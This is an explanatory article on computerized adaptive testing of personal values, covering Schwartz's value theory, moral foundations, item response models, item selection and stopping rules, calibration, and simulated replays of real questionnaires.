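# Adaptive testing of personal values: measuring what someone cares about with few questions

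## What is a value test, and why make it shorter?

Adaptive testing of personal values means estimating what a person cares about by choosing each question based on their earlier answers. Psychologists developed the method for ability tests, in which a program gives a harder problem after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Most value tests still give everyone the same fixed list of questions. Researchers use the answers to estimate how much weight a person gives to broad goals such as security, tradition, success or other people's welfare. They then use these estimates to study voting, career choice, religious observance and many other topics. The lists in common use have between 10 and 57 questions.

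### What counts as a value

The theory behind most of these tests comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He defines basic values as goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide a person's life. Schwartz (2022) adds that people hold their values in an order of priority and are rarely conscious of using them, usually noticing a value only when a decision sets it against another they cherish. A test of values therefore has to measure these lasting, general goals rather than the particular things people like or approve of.

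An attitude is about something specific, and several values usually underlie it. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz analyzed how more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey answered a statement that gay people should be free to live as they wish. Agreement correlated with valuing hedonism and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and disagreement with valuing conformity and tradition. Inferring a single value from one attitude is therefore risky. Someone who picks free speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government.

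Attitudes also shift with the news. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz describes a four-question index by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, which sorts people into "materialists" and "postmaterialists" by the goals they choose for their country. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each class changed substantially, though presumably their deeper priorities had not changed.

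A moral judgment about one case is narrower still. Whether a doctor was wrong to lie to a patient depends on the facts of the case as well as on the values of the person judging. A preference between two AI answers is similarly narrow and can also depend on things other than values. Companies collect these preferences in bulk by showing people two chatbot replies and recording which one they pick. A person may pick a reply because it is shorter, friendlier, or simply correct. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) defines a value as what someone considers important, a belief as what someone views as true, and a preference as what someone selects over something else.

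### Schwartz's circle

Schwartz derived ten values from three things every human life requires: meeting biological needs, coordinating with other people, and keeping the group alive. He arranged them in a circle. Neighbours on the circle, such as power and achievement, tend to go together because the same action often serves both. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict because an action that serves one usually works against the other. For instance, seeking novelty undermines old customs, and seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others.

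The circle divides into four higher-order groups, which form two opposed pairs. Openness to change stands against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

| Higher-order group | The ten values | The 19 values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Self-direction in thought; self-direction in action |
| | Stimulation | Stimulation |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Hedonism |
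| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Achievement |
| | Power | Dominance over people; control of resources; face (public image, bordering on security) |
| Conservation | Security | Personal security; societal security |
| | Conformity | Conformity to rules; avoiding upset to others |
| | Tradition | Tradition; humility (bordering on self-transcendence) |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Caring; dependability |
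| | Universalism | Concern for all people; nature; tolerance |

The right-hand column comes from *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012). Schwartz had said from the start that the circle is a continuum, like the colour wheel, and that dividing it into ten values was somewhat arbitrary. Finer divisions turned out to be useful because they showed differences that a single score, such as one for security, would have hidden. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society were more likely to expect harm from immigration, but valuing one's own personal security did not predict this.

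There was also a technical reason for using narrower values. The ten values are broad, so Schwartz had chosen varied items to cover each one, and answers to varied items correlate weakly with one another. Narrower values can be measured with more similar items. Schwartz and Cieciuch later tested 53,472 people with the questionnaire for the 19 values. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, they report that it measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups, and two more in most. Researchers who need less detail can merge neighbouring values back into the ten, or into the four groups.

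Tests in this family mostly use two kinds of item. In the older Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate abstract values directly. *Wisdom and value orientations*, which used the German version, gives "respect for tradition (preservation of time-honored customs)" as an example. Respondents rate how far this is a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (extremely important).

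People with little schooling found that hard, so Schwartz and his colleagues wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a set of short descriptions of imaginary people. One reads: "Being very successful is important to her. She likes to impress other people." Respondents rate how much each person is like them, on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The wording deliberately avoids the word "value". Respondents also deliberately compare the portrait with themselves, so that they consider only what the portrait contains. If they compared themselves with the portrait, they might think of many things about themselves that it leaves out.

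### Moral foundations

The other main family is based on moral foundations theory, which covers only what people consider when they judge whether something is right or wrong. It is narrower than Schwartz's circle, which includes goals with no particular moral standing, such as pleasure and wealth. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues propose that such judgments rest on a handful of distinct intuitive concerns. The 30-item *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) covers five: harm and care, fairness and reciprocity, loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity or sanctity.

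Half of the items list considerations, such as whether someone was cruel or showed a lack of loyalty, and respondents rate how relevant each is to their moral thinking, from 0 to 5. For the other half, respondents agree or disagree with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue." Each foundation has six items, so scores run from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care and 20.5 on fairness, compared with 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity. Liberals generally score a bit higher than moderates on care and fairness and much lower on the other three, and conservatives show the opposite pattern.

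In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and colleagues published a revision with 36 items. They split fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they have earned), so the revision has six foundations with six items each.

### Reliability and validity

A values test might ask six questions about purity instead of one to make the score more reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than error. Any single answer contains some error, from sources such as a misread word, a passing mood or a quirk in the phrasing, and averaging over several answers cancels part of it. If a scale has reliability r and a researcher makes it k times as long with items of the same quality, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the new reliability as k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r). Each added question raises reliability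 by less than the one before. For example, a two-item scale with a reliability of .60 would reach .75 with four items and .82 with six, and would drop to .43 if cut to one.

A test's reliability, r, can be used to calculate its standard error, the typical size of the error in one person's score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores multiplied by √(1 − r). Schwartz reports a sample of Israeli students whose tradition scores on a portrait questionnaire had a standard deviation of 0.81 on the six-point scale. Internal consistency, which estimates reliability from how well the items agree with one another, was only .37. These figures give a typical error of about 0.64, not much smaller than the typical difference between students.

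That is probably too pessimistic. The old tradition scale mixed respect for custom with modesty, and a person can easily have one without the other, so people's answers to its items differ for reasons that have little to do with noise. When students answered a portrait questionnaire twice, their two tradition scores correlated at .81 over two weeks in Israel and .80 over six weeks in Germany. With a reliability of .81 and the same spread of scores, the error falls to about 0.35.

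Over longer periods the correlations are lower. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed a panel of adults from 2008 to 2020, and the average correlation between people's rankings was .53 after one year and .44 after twelve. Most of the drop from a perfect correlation of 1 had appeared after one year, which looks more like measurement noise than people changing their values. The figures fit the idea that values last, but they also show that one round of answers measures those values imprecisely.

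Validity is separate from reliability. It is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what it is said to measure. Six near-identical questions about going to church would give a very reliable score, but that score would measure churchgoing and be a poor guide to how much someone values tradition in general. Some evidence of validity comes from comparing instruments. In the Israeli sample, scores for the same value from the rating survey and from the portraits correlated between .44 and .70, and always more strongly than scores for different values did. Other evidence comes from outside the questionnaire. Economics students in Israel gave more importance to power than humanities students did, as Schwartz had predicted. Critics have questioned whether such evidence is good enough.

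### One value or a whole profile

A researcher who only wants to know how traditional people are can ask only about tradition. But researchers often want a value profile, meaning a person's positions on several values at once, including which matter more than others. Schwartz argues that the profile, rather than any single value, guides behaviour, because nearly every choice involves trading one value against another.

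Profiles need more questions, partly because they cover more values and partly because researchers usually correct each score for the person's general level. Some people rate nearly everything as important, while others give high ratings sparingly. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents survey scales, recommends subtracting a person's average over all items from each value score. Suppose one person gives tradition a 5 and averages 5.2 overall, while another gives it a 4 and averages 3.1. Their corrected scores are −0.2 and +0.9, so the second person counts as placing tradition higher among her priorities. The correction needs answers about every value, so a test that skips some of them changes the baseline for the rest.

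Comparisons within a profile are also noisier than single scores. If the scores for tradition and self-direction each have an independent error of 0.35, the difference between them has an error of about 0.5. A test can therefore be precise enough to show that someone cares a lot about tradition, but not whether they care about it more than self-direction.

### What length costs

| Instrument | Items | What it covers | Items for each |
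|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 56 or 57 | 10 values | 3 to 8 (46 items scored) |
| Revised Portrait Values Questionnaire | 57 | 19 values | 3 |
| Original Portrait Values Questionnaire | 40 | 10 values | varies |
| European Social Survey version | 21 | 10 values | 2 (3 for universalism) |
| Twenty Item Values Inventory | 20 | 10 values | 2 |
| Ten Item Values Inventory | 10 | 10 values | 1 |
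| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 30, plus 2 attention checks | 5 foundations | 6 |
| Revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire | 36 | 6 foundations | 6 |

The organisers of the European Social Survey, which has questioned people across the continent every two years since 2002, gave Schwartz room for 21 items. He expected these to take five or six minutes. At that pace, the value questions took roughly 5,000 hours of interviews in the 2012 round, which had 54,673 respondents in 29 countries. Using 57 items would take about 15 minutes per person and more than 13,000 hours in total, though somewhat less in practice because the newer items are single sentences. A longer test means paying interviewers for the extra time or dropping other questions from the survey.

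The harm from drop-out and carelessness is harder to estimate. A respondent who gives up halfway leaves an incomplete profile, and if impatient people give up more often, the remaining sample will over-represent patient people. A respondent who stays but stops reading gives random answers that look just like real ones. Graham, Haidt and Nosek included two questions to catch such people, one of which asked how relevant it is to right and wrong that someone was good at math. *When cultures clash* cut the revised portrait questionnaire from three items per value to two to reduce participants' fatigue. Each participant still faced 64 items, because the study covered 16 values and asked about two cultures.

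Fixed short forms are the obvious remedy. In *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)*, Sandy, Gosling and colleagues (2016) used answers from about 38,000 people to cut the 40 portraits to 20 and then to ten, and checked the result on another 29,000. The short versions largely reproduced the correlations found with the full questionnaire. But the ten-portrait version has only one portrait per value, so a single misreading can distort a person's score. Everyone also gets the same portraits, whether or not the researcher learns anything new from their answers.

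An adaptive test is designed to get more information from each question. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the person's values, using a statistical model of how people with different values respond to each question. It then picks the next question that is likely to reduce the uncertainty most. The test can stop sooner for someone whose answers are clear than for someone whose answers are not.

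Developers of AI systems also have a reason to want a shorter test, since chatbots now give personal advice and act on people's behalf, and few users would answer 57 questions first. The alternative is to guess users' values from their conversations. Yun and colleagues tried this with 20 people who had texted a chatbot for a month. The AI's predictions of their answers to the 57-item questionnaire matched their real answers only moderately, overestimating self-direction and underestimating tradition.

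## How does an adaptive test work?

An adaptive test has to place people on one scale even though they answered different questions. Counting agreements doesn't work, because someone who agrees with four mild statements about tradition may care less about it than someone who agrees with two strong ones. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, addresses this by calculating the probability of each answer from the person's position on the scale and the properties of the question, or item. Psychometricians call the position the latent trait and write it as θ (theta). In a value test, θ could be how much someone values tradition.

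The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers usually set the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 in a reference group. A person with θ = 1 then values tradition one standard deviation more than the average member of that group.

Computerized adaptive testing (CAT) adds a program that uses these models to pick each question. *Adaptive Inventories*, by Montgomery and Rossiter, lists a business-school admissions test, the US military's aptitude battery and the National Institutes of Health's patient questionnaires among its uses. The mathematics also works for questions without right or wrong answers, with "yes" replacing "correct" throughout.

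### A model of one answer

The usual starting point for yes/no items is the two-parameter logistic model:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter b is the item's location, the level of θ at which a person has a 50% chance of agreeing. In an ability test, b is the difficulty of the problem, and in a value test it is how strongly someone must hold the value before they are more likely than not to agree. On a tradition scale, "I like to keep the customs I grew up with" would have a fairly low location, and "Customs should rarely change, even when few people see the point of them" would have a higher one.

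The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which sets how quickly agreement rises around the location. If an item has b = 1 and a = 2, people at θ = 0 agree with it 12% of the time, people at 1 half of the time and people at 2 about 88% of the time. With a = 0.5, the same groups would agree 38%, 50% and 62% of the time, so a yes would be weak evidence of which group a person belongs to. Low discrimination often means the answer depends on something besides the value being measured. Agreement with a statement about attending church, for example, depends on belief in God as well as on respect for custom.

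Papers differ in how they scale the discrimination parameter, *a*. *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing* (Han, 2018) multiplies it by 1.702, as many papers do, so a discrimination of 1 in one paper can equal 1.7 in another.

The model assumes that the probability of agreeing with a statement always rises with θ. This is false for some attitude statements, which people can reject because their θ is either too low or too high. A different class of models handles these statements.

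### Ratings instead of yes or no

Most value questionnaires ask for a rating. The psychometrician Fumiko Samejima extended the model to ratings in 1969, and her graded response model treats a rating as a stack of yes/no questions. Is the rating at least 2? Is it at least 3? Each boundary k has its own location, and all the boundaries of an item share one discrimination:

P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

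P(rating = k) = P(rating ≥ k) − P(rating ≥ k + 1)

A six-point scale like the one in the Portrait Values Questionnaire has five boundaries. Suppose a portrait has a = 1.5 and boundaries at −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A person at θ = 0 is most likely to choose 4, with a probability of 36%, and has a 10% chance of choosing 6. A person at θ = 1 has a 32% chance of choosing 6.

At least one bank of Schwartz's items already exists in this form, in catSurv, a free package for running adaptive surveys in the statistical language R. R Documentation's *Conservation (Schwartz Values) Cat Object* describes 14 items from the Schwartz Value Survey, including "humble", "national security", "devout" and "clean", with graded response parameters for each. The survey's rating scale has nine options, so each item has eight boundaries and a discrimination, which makes 126 parameters for the whole bank.

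### What the models take for granted

Both models assume that one trait accounts for the answers to all the items on a scale. The conservation bank does not fully fit this assumption, since Schwartz treats security, conformity and tradition as separate, adjacent values on his circle. No single θ accurately describes someone who is devout but cares little about national security. A fixed questionnaire would give that person the same mix of items as everyone else, but in an adaptive test the score can depend on whether the program asks about religion or about the nation, so two people with identical values could get different scores.

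The other assumption is local independence, which means that once θ is known, one answer does not help predict another. The conservation bank includes both "respect for tradition" and "honoring of parents and elders". If people who rate one highly also rate the other highly for reasons beyond their general level of conservation, such as a wish to appear consistent, the program counts the same evidence twice. The standard error it reports is then too small, and a test that stops at a set precision stops too early. Wang, Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors*, call the assumption a simplification but keep it in their own, quite different model because it makes the updating easy to compute.

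### Which questions are worth asking

Statisticians measure the worth of a question by its information, which is how much the answer is expected to narrow the uncertainty about θ. For a yes/no item under the two-parameter model, the information at a given θ is

I(θ) = a² · P · (1 − P)

where P is the probability of a yes at that θ. The product P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when a yes and a no are equally likely, and falls towards zero as the answer becomes predictable. With a = 2, an item located exactly at the person's own level has information of 4 × 0.25 = 1.0. If the item lies two units away, the person gives the expected answer 98% of the time and the information is only about 0.07. It would take some 14 questions of that kind to do the work of one on target.

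Fixed questionnaires contain many such questions because a list meant for everyone has to cover the whole range. *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Public Opinion Surveys* (Montgomery and Cutler, 2013) illustrates this with a simulated respondent whose true position is −1 and a bank of 60 yes/no items. In a well-spread fixed test of five items, the last two lie so far above the respondent's position that a yes is almost impossible. Asking them therefore hardly changes the estimate, which ends at −0.53. Five adaptively chosen items give an estimate of −0.89. The simulation is a best case for the method because the answers follow the model perfectly, but the reason for the difference also applies to real tests.

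Information adds up across items, and it determines the standard error:

SE(θ) = 1 / √(sum of the information of all items answered)

Halving the error therefore requires four times as much information. An item's information grows with the square of its discrimination, a, so one item with a discrimination of 2 gives as much information as four items with a discrimination of 1, provided that all of them are well matched to the person's level.

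In a value test, a rating item can be informative about a wider range of people than a yes/no item. *Online Calibration of Polytomous Items Under the Graded Response Model* gives the information for that model as a² times a sum over the response options. For the six-point portrait above, the formula gives 0.70 at θ = 0 and 0.51 at θ = 2. A yes/no item with the same discrimination, located at 0, gives 0.56 and 0.10. The portrait stays useful far from its centre because some boundary between two ratings is always near the person. Adaptive selection therefore has fewer uninformative questions to remove from a rating questionnaire than from a yes/no one, but only if people use the six options as the model assumes.

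### From one answer to the next

The program starts with a guess about the person, called the prior. Usually this is a normal distribution centred on the population average, so that everyone begins as a probably average person with a wide margin of error. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick the unused item that promises to reduce the uncertainty most.
2. Ask it and record the answer.
3. Update the estimate of θ and its standard error.
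4. Check the stopping rule, and either finish or return to step 1.

The update uses Bayes' rule. The program takes a grid of possible values of θ and multiplies the prior weight of each value by the probability that a person there would have given the answers received so far. The result, after rescaling, is the posterior distribution, and its mean is the new estimate:

θ̂ = Σ θ · w(θ) · L(θ) / Σ w(θ) · L(θ)

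Here w(θ) is the prior weight and L(θ) is the product of the probabilities of all the answers so far. The standard deviation of the posterior serves as the standard error. In *Adaptive EAP Estimation of Ability in a Microcomputer Environment*, Bock and Mislevy (1982) recommended this method partly because the computers of the time could run it. A test designer can calculate the response probabilities at every grid point in advance and store them with the items, leaving only sums and products to compute during the test.

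Their other reason still applies. The main alternative, maximum likelihood, ignores the prior and picks the θ that makes the observed answers most probable. If a respondent has answered only yes, no such value exists, because a higher θ always fits slightly better. After one question, every respondent's answers are all the same, and after three, many respondents' still are. The posterior mean stays finite even then. Han reports that some testing programmes use it for the early questions and switch to maximum likelihood for the final score.

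Using a prior pulls estimates towards the average, an effect known as shrinkage. The less evidence the answers provide, the closer the estimate stays to the middle of the prior. In Bock and Mislevy's simulations, once reliability reached .9, the bias was at most about 0.1 standard deviations for 95% of the population and larger for people at the extremes. Short value tests will often fall below that reliability, and shrinkage can then affect figures for whole populations as well as for individuals.

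The width of the prior also affects which questions people get. Montgomery and Cutler tried several widths for short tests. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the program kept choosing items suited to the average person until it had collected many answers. With a standard deviation of 10, it chose extreme, uninformative items after the first few. They settled on about 1.3 for choosing items and 1 for the final score.

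### Five questions about tradition

This example runs the whole procedure on a made-up bank of 17 yes/no statements about tradition. The statements all have a discrimination of a = 2, and their locations run from −2 to 2 in steps of a quarter. The prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The program always picks the unused statement with the most information at the current estimate. Because the discriminations are equal, that is the statement located nearest the estimate.

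| Statement | Location | Answer | Estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the test) | | | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| I like to keep the customs I grew up with. | 0 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| It matters to me that children learn the old customs. | 0.5 | Yes | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| I follow my family's customs even when they are inconvenient. | 1 | No | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| It bothers me when people drop a custom without a good reason. | 0.75 | Yes | 0.93 | 0.51 |
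| Customs should rarely change, even when few people see the point of them. | 1.25 | No | 0.77 | 0.46 |

Before the test, θ = 1 and θ = −1 were equally plausible. People with θ = 1 agree with the opening statement 88% of the time, and people with θ = −1 only 12% of the time, so after the person agrees, θ = 1 is more than seven times as plausible as θ = −1. The estimate rises to 0.61, and the program presents a stronger statement. The person agrees again, then disagrees with an even stronger one.

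The third answer, a no, reduces the standard error more than the second answer, a yes, because the respondent's position now has a likely upper limit as well as a lower one. If the third answer had also been yes, the estimate would have been 1.36 with a standard error of 0.64. The last two answers move the estimate back and forth by smaller amounts. By the fifth question, the program has already used the two statements closest to its estimate, so it has to use one about a third of a unit away.

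The final standard error of 0.46 corresponds to a reliability of about .79. A fixed test with statements at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 would have given a standard error of 0.58 for a respondent who agreed with the lower three and rejected the upper two. The adaptive result is still not very precise, with a rough 95% range from about −0.15 to 1.7. This person is probably more attached to tradition than average, but could be slightly below average or among the most traditional 5% of the population. A discrimination of 2 is also an optimistic assumption for a single statement about values.

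### Rules for choosing the next item

The rule in the example, maximum information, is the oldest and simplest. Its weakness is that it relies on the current estimate, which is least accurate at the start. Suppose a highly discriminating item (a = 3) and a less discriminating one (a = 1) are both located exactly at the estimate. If the estimate is right, their information is 2.25 and 0.25. If the person is really 1.5 units away, the figures are 0.10 and 0.15, so the less discriminating item is more informative. Chang and Ying (1996) therefore argue in *A Global Information Approach to Computerized Adaptive Testing* that a less discriminating item may be the better choice while the estimate is still uncertain.

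One remedy is to look at the whole posterior distribution. The minimum expected posterior variance rule works out, for every unused item, how uncertain the program would be after a yes and after a no, and weights the two by their probabilities:

P(yes) · Var(θ | yes) + P(no) · Var(θ | no)

The program picks the statement with the lowest expected variance. At the start of the tradition test, the variance is 1. The statement at 0 would lower it to 0.63 whichever answer came. For the statement at 2, a no is 93% likely and would lower the variance only to 0.88, while a yes would lower it to 0.63, so the expected variance is 0.86. The program therefore asks the statement at 0. Montgomery and Cutler prefer this rule for short surveys, and it is the default in catSurv. *Computerized Adaptive Testing for Survey Research*, the catSurv manual by Montgomery and Rossiter, lists eight other criteria,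 not counting random choice.

Chang and Ying's own remedy uses Kullback–Leibler information, a general measure of how easily data can distinguish two hypotheses. For a yes/no item it is

K(θ) = P̂ · ln(P̂ / P(θ)) + (1 − P̂) · ln((1 − P̂) / (1 − P(θ)))

where P̂ is the probability of a yes at the current estimate and P(θ) the probability at some other value. Ordinary information concerns only the ability to tell the estimate apart from its closest neighbours. K also covers values further off. The program adds up K over an interval around the estimate and takes the item with the largest total. It narrows the interval in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers, so the rule considers a wide range of possible positions early on and a small one later.

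All these rules choose increasingly similar questions as the test gets longer. The posterior shrinks to a narrow peak around the estimate, and averaging over a narrow peak gives nearly the same result as using the value at its centre. K is also related to ordinary information, which equals the curvature of K at the estimate. The rules differ most in short tests, because the estimate is still very uncertain and each rule handles that uncertainty differently.

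Chang and Ying simulated 40-question tests with items from a national US reading assessment, for people at four levels of ability. The Kullback–Leibler rule clearly reduced the average squared error for people at −2. For the other three groups it helped noticeably only early in the test, and after 30 questions it made essentially no difference. Chen, Ankenmann and Chang (2000) found a smaller effect in *A Comparison of Item Selection Rules at the Early Stages*. Four alternatives did marginally better than maximum information early on for people at −3 and −2, and no rule had an advantage in tests of more than ten items. A value test of five or ten questions never gets past the early stage, so the more careful rules are a sensible default, though the gain is probably small and mainly for people with unusual values.

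Each of these rules picks the best next question as if it were the last, although a different question might make a better pair with the one after it. Wang, Wu and Zeevi note that finding the best complete strategy is generally intractable, which is why this one-step lookahead is so common. In machine learning, the same approach is called active learning.

An adaptive test can also overuse its most discriminating items. Han describes a simulated test that draws 30 questions from a bank of 300 by maximum information. The program uses high-discrimination items again and again and rarely uses many of the others. Exam boards dislike this because overused questions leak. Leaks matter little for a value test, but overuse can narrow what it measures. If the most discriminating conservation items all concerned religion, a five-question test would become a measure of religiosity, even though its standard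 error would be small. Exam designers address this problem with content balancing. In one version, the program tracks the share of questions from each topic and picks the next one from the topic furthest below its target.

### When to stop

A fixed-length test asks everyone the same number of questions. Survey researchers tend to prefer this because they pay for interview time and need to know the cost in advance. Its precision varies from person to person and is usually worst for people near the ends of the scale, where the question bank has few suitable questions.

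A fixed-precision test continues until the standard error falls below a target. With a target of 0.5, the tradition test above would have stopped after exactly five questions. Bock and Mislevy point out that equal errors make scores easier to use as data, since many standard methods assume that the error is the same for everyone. They also show how the cost rises with the target. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, reliability equals 1 − SE², and the smallest number of perfectly aimed yes/no questions follows from the information formula:

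| Target standard error | Reliability | Questions with a = 2 | Questions with a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | .75 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.4 | .84 | 6 | 21 |
| 0.3 | .91 | 11 | 41 |
| 0.2 | .96 | 24 | 96 |

Real tests need more items than this, because the program cannot choose the best items until it has an accurate estimate of the person's position. Rating items provide more information than yes/no items with the same discrimination. At 0.70 units of information each, 14 portraits like the one described earlier would reduce the error for an average person to about 0.30. A bank the size of the conservation bank could therefore just about reach that target if the test used every item, but then the test would not be adaptive.

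Test length also varies under this rule. Bock and Mislevy simulated 500 sessions of a vocabulary test with a target of 0.3. Half finished within 24 questions and 95% within 30, but the slowest took 38. Someone whose position lies beyond the last item in the bank may never reach the target.

Most designers therefore combine rules. In catSurv, a researcher can stop the test at a given length or standard error, or when no remaining item would add more than a set amount of information. The researcher can also require a minimum number of questions. The rule about remaining items suits small banks of value questions, because it spares people questions that would hardly change their score. Precision targets are largely a matter of judgment. *Development and Validation of an Item Bank for Depression Screening*, for instance, tried five standard errors between 0.2 and 0.6, which correspond to reliabilities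 from .96 down to .64.

### Several values at once

A value profile needs an estimate for each value. A multidimensional adaptive test estimates all the values together. Its prior includes the correlations between values that are neighbours or opposites on Schwartz's circle, so an answer about one value also shifts the estimates of the others. Running a separate adaptive test for each value is simpler but ignores these correlations.

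Suppose that tradition and conformity correlate at .6 in the population, and that the respondent from the example has answered only the five questions about tradition. The estimate for conformity is then .6 times the estimate for tradition, or 0.46. Its standard error is

SE(conformity) = √(1 − ρ² · (1 − SE(tradition)²))

where ρ is the correlation. This comes to 0.85, compared with 1.00 before the test. For a value that correlates at −.6 with tradition, the estimate would be −0.46 with the same error.

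Five questions about a neighbouring value help modestly, but less than one well-aimed yes/no question about conformity, which would have cut the error to 0.80. Using answers about neighbouring values helps mainly when a test covers many values with two or three questions each and every estimate can draw on several neighbours.

Choosing the next item becomes harder because the program must weigh progress on one value against progress on another. Information becomes a matrix with a row and a column for each value. The program adds the matrices of the items already asked and the candidate item to the inverse of the prior covariance matrix, which carries the correlations between values. *LASSO-Based Pattern Recognition for Replenished Items With Graded Responses* uses two common rules. Under A-optimality, the program inverts this total and picks the item that minimizes the sum of the error variances.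 Under D-optimality, it picks the item that maximizes the determinant of the total, which minimizes the size of the region where the person's whole profile probably lies. Both rules count all the information an item provides, including information about values it does not mention.

The drawback is that the prior describes typical people. If someone loves old customs but dislikes obeying rules, the test will start with too high an estimate of their conformity, and only direct questions about conformity can correct it. Such people are often the interesting ones in a study of value profiles. A cautious designer would require at least one or two direct questions on every value, even when the selection rule would not choose them.

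### Calibration

Before an adaptive test can be used, researchers must estimate the item parameters, a step called calibration. They write a large set of items, give them to a sample of people, and fit the model by finding the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. This step also fixes the zero and the unit of the scale. The researchers then discard items that do not fit the model or that discriminate poorly.

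Montgomery and Cutler put together 70 political knowledge questions for this purpose, most of them from earlier national surveys, gave them to 810 people recruited online and dropped six that performed badly. Their sample knew more about politics than the American public does, and they warn that this limits the use of their parameters for other populations. For the conservation bank, the developers combined 8,173 volunteers from an online personality project with 718 people whom the polling company YouGov had matched to the population on age, gender, race and education. They set the average of the prior to the YouGov group's average, which was 0.48, well above the scale's zero. A program that assumed an average of 0 would have started people too low, and after a short test many of their scores would still have been too low.

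Montgomery and Rossiter note that researchers can split the items among people in the calibration sample, as long as the sets overlap enough to be linked. Once a test is running, designers can add new items by including a few in each session without counting them toward the score. *Online Calibration of Polytomous Items Under the Graded Response Model* simulates such a design, in which each of 3,000 people answers 20 established items and five new ones.

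Adaptive tests take a lot of work to set up because their items must be calibrated first. A psychologist can write a ten-item fixed scale and use it the same week, but an adaptive test needs several times as many items, and hundreds or thousands of people have to answer them before the test can save anyone time. Montgomery and Rossiter recommend the method only when a researcher has many more items than they want to ask and believes that the parameters hold from one sample to the next. The program also treats the estimated parameters as exact, so its standard errors leave out any calibration error.

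The model assumes that an item's parameters stay the same for every person and at every position in the test, which is a strong assumption for values. The location of "devout" may differ between a religious country and a secular one, even among people equally attached to tradition. An item's position could also matter. During calibration, people usually see the item somewhere in a long questionnaire, but in the adaptive test one person may see it first and another right after a question about obedience.

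## How many questions does it save?

For a single trait measured with yes/no questions, an adaptive test can need about 40% fewer questions than a fixed one. That figure comes from a test of political knowledge, and part of the saving is due to which fixed test was used for comparison. Most value questionnaires use rating items, for which the saving over a good short form is smaller and may be close to zero for people who score near the average. Nearly all the evidence comes from research on personality and politics. Adaptive tests of Schwartz's values exist, but nobody seems to have published a live trial of one.

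### Ready-made banks for Schwartz's values

Version 1.5.0 of catSurv, the R package for adaptive surveys, includes calibrated item banks for all four of Schwartz's higher-order groups. It also has banks for related traits such as right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation (a preference for some groups ranking above others).

The conservation bank described earlier has 14 items. catSurv's *Self-Transcendence (Schwartz Values) Cat Object* lists 13, including "equality", "a world of beauty", "honest" and "forgiving". The developers calibrated these 13 in the same way, on 8,415 volunteers and 718 YouGov respondents.

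The YouGov respondents averaged 0.004 on the self-transcendence scale, compared with the 0.48 that R Documentation gives for conservation. Volunteers made up more than 90% of each sample, so zero on each scale mostly reflects their answers. The volunteers were therefore probably less attached to order and tradition than the public, but about as concerned for others.

These banks are small. A five-question conservation test can choose from 14 items, while the political knowledge bank described earlier has 64. According to the online guide to catSurv, researchers who run an adaptive test in Qualtrics, a common survey program, must also fix its length in advance. Adapting the questions there improves precision but doesn't shorten the test for people whose answers are clear.

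In *So many questions, so little time*, Montgomery and Rossiter (2020) found that adaptive batteries were more precise and accurate than fixed batteries cut down from the same items, both in a simulation and in an experiment. They also fielded an adaptive battery in the 2016 pilot of the American National Election Study. Their experiment on authoritarianism seems to be the nearest thing to a live test of values. Jacob Montgomery's *Calibration Data for Adaptive Versions of Common Personality Inventories* covers several inventories, including Schwartz's values. The help pages for the value banks mention raw data only from YouGov or Qualtrics, so the volunteers' answers may not be public. Even the smaller YouGov or Qualtrics set would let researchers check how a shorter value test would have scored the same people.

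### Replaying finished questionnaires

In such a check, a program uses questionnaires that people have already completed. It picks an item, looks up the person's answer, updates its estimate and picks again, ignoring answers to the items it did not choose. This needs no new respondents and uses real answers, which may not fit the statistical model. It cannot show how people would have answered if the questions had come in a different order.

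Hol, Vorst and Mellenbergh (2008), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing of Personality Traits*, simulated adaptive testing with a Dutch dominance scale. Psychology students in Amsterdam had rated how well 40 adjectives, such as "strong", described them, from 0 to 4. The researchers dropped four adjectives that discriminated poorly between levels of dominance and calibrated the other 36 on 1,925 students. They then replayed the answers of another 1,517 students as adaptive tests with several precision targets.

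| Target standard error | Average number of items used | Correlation with the 36-item estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28.1 | .996 |
| 0.4 | 11.7 | .949 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | .895 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | .881 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | .827 |

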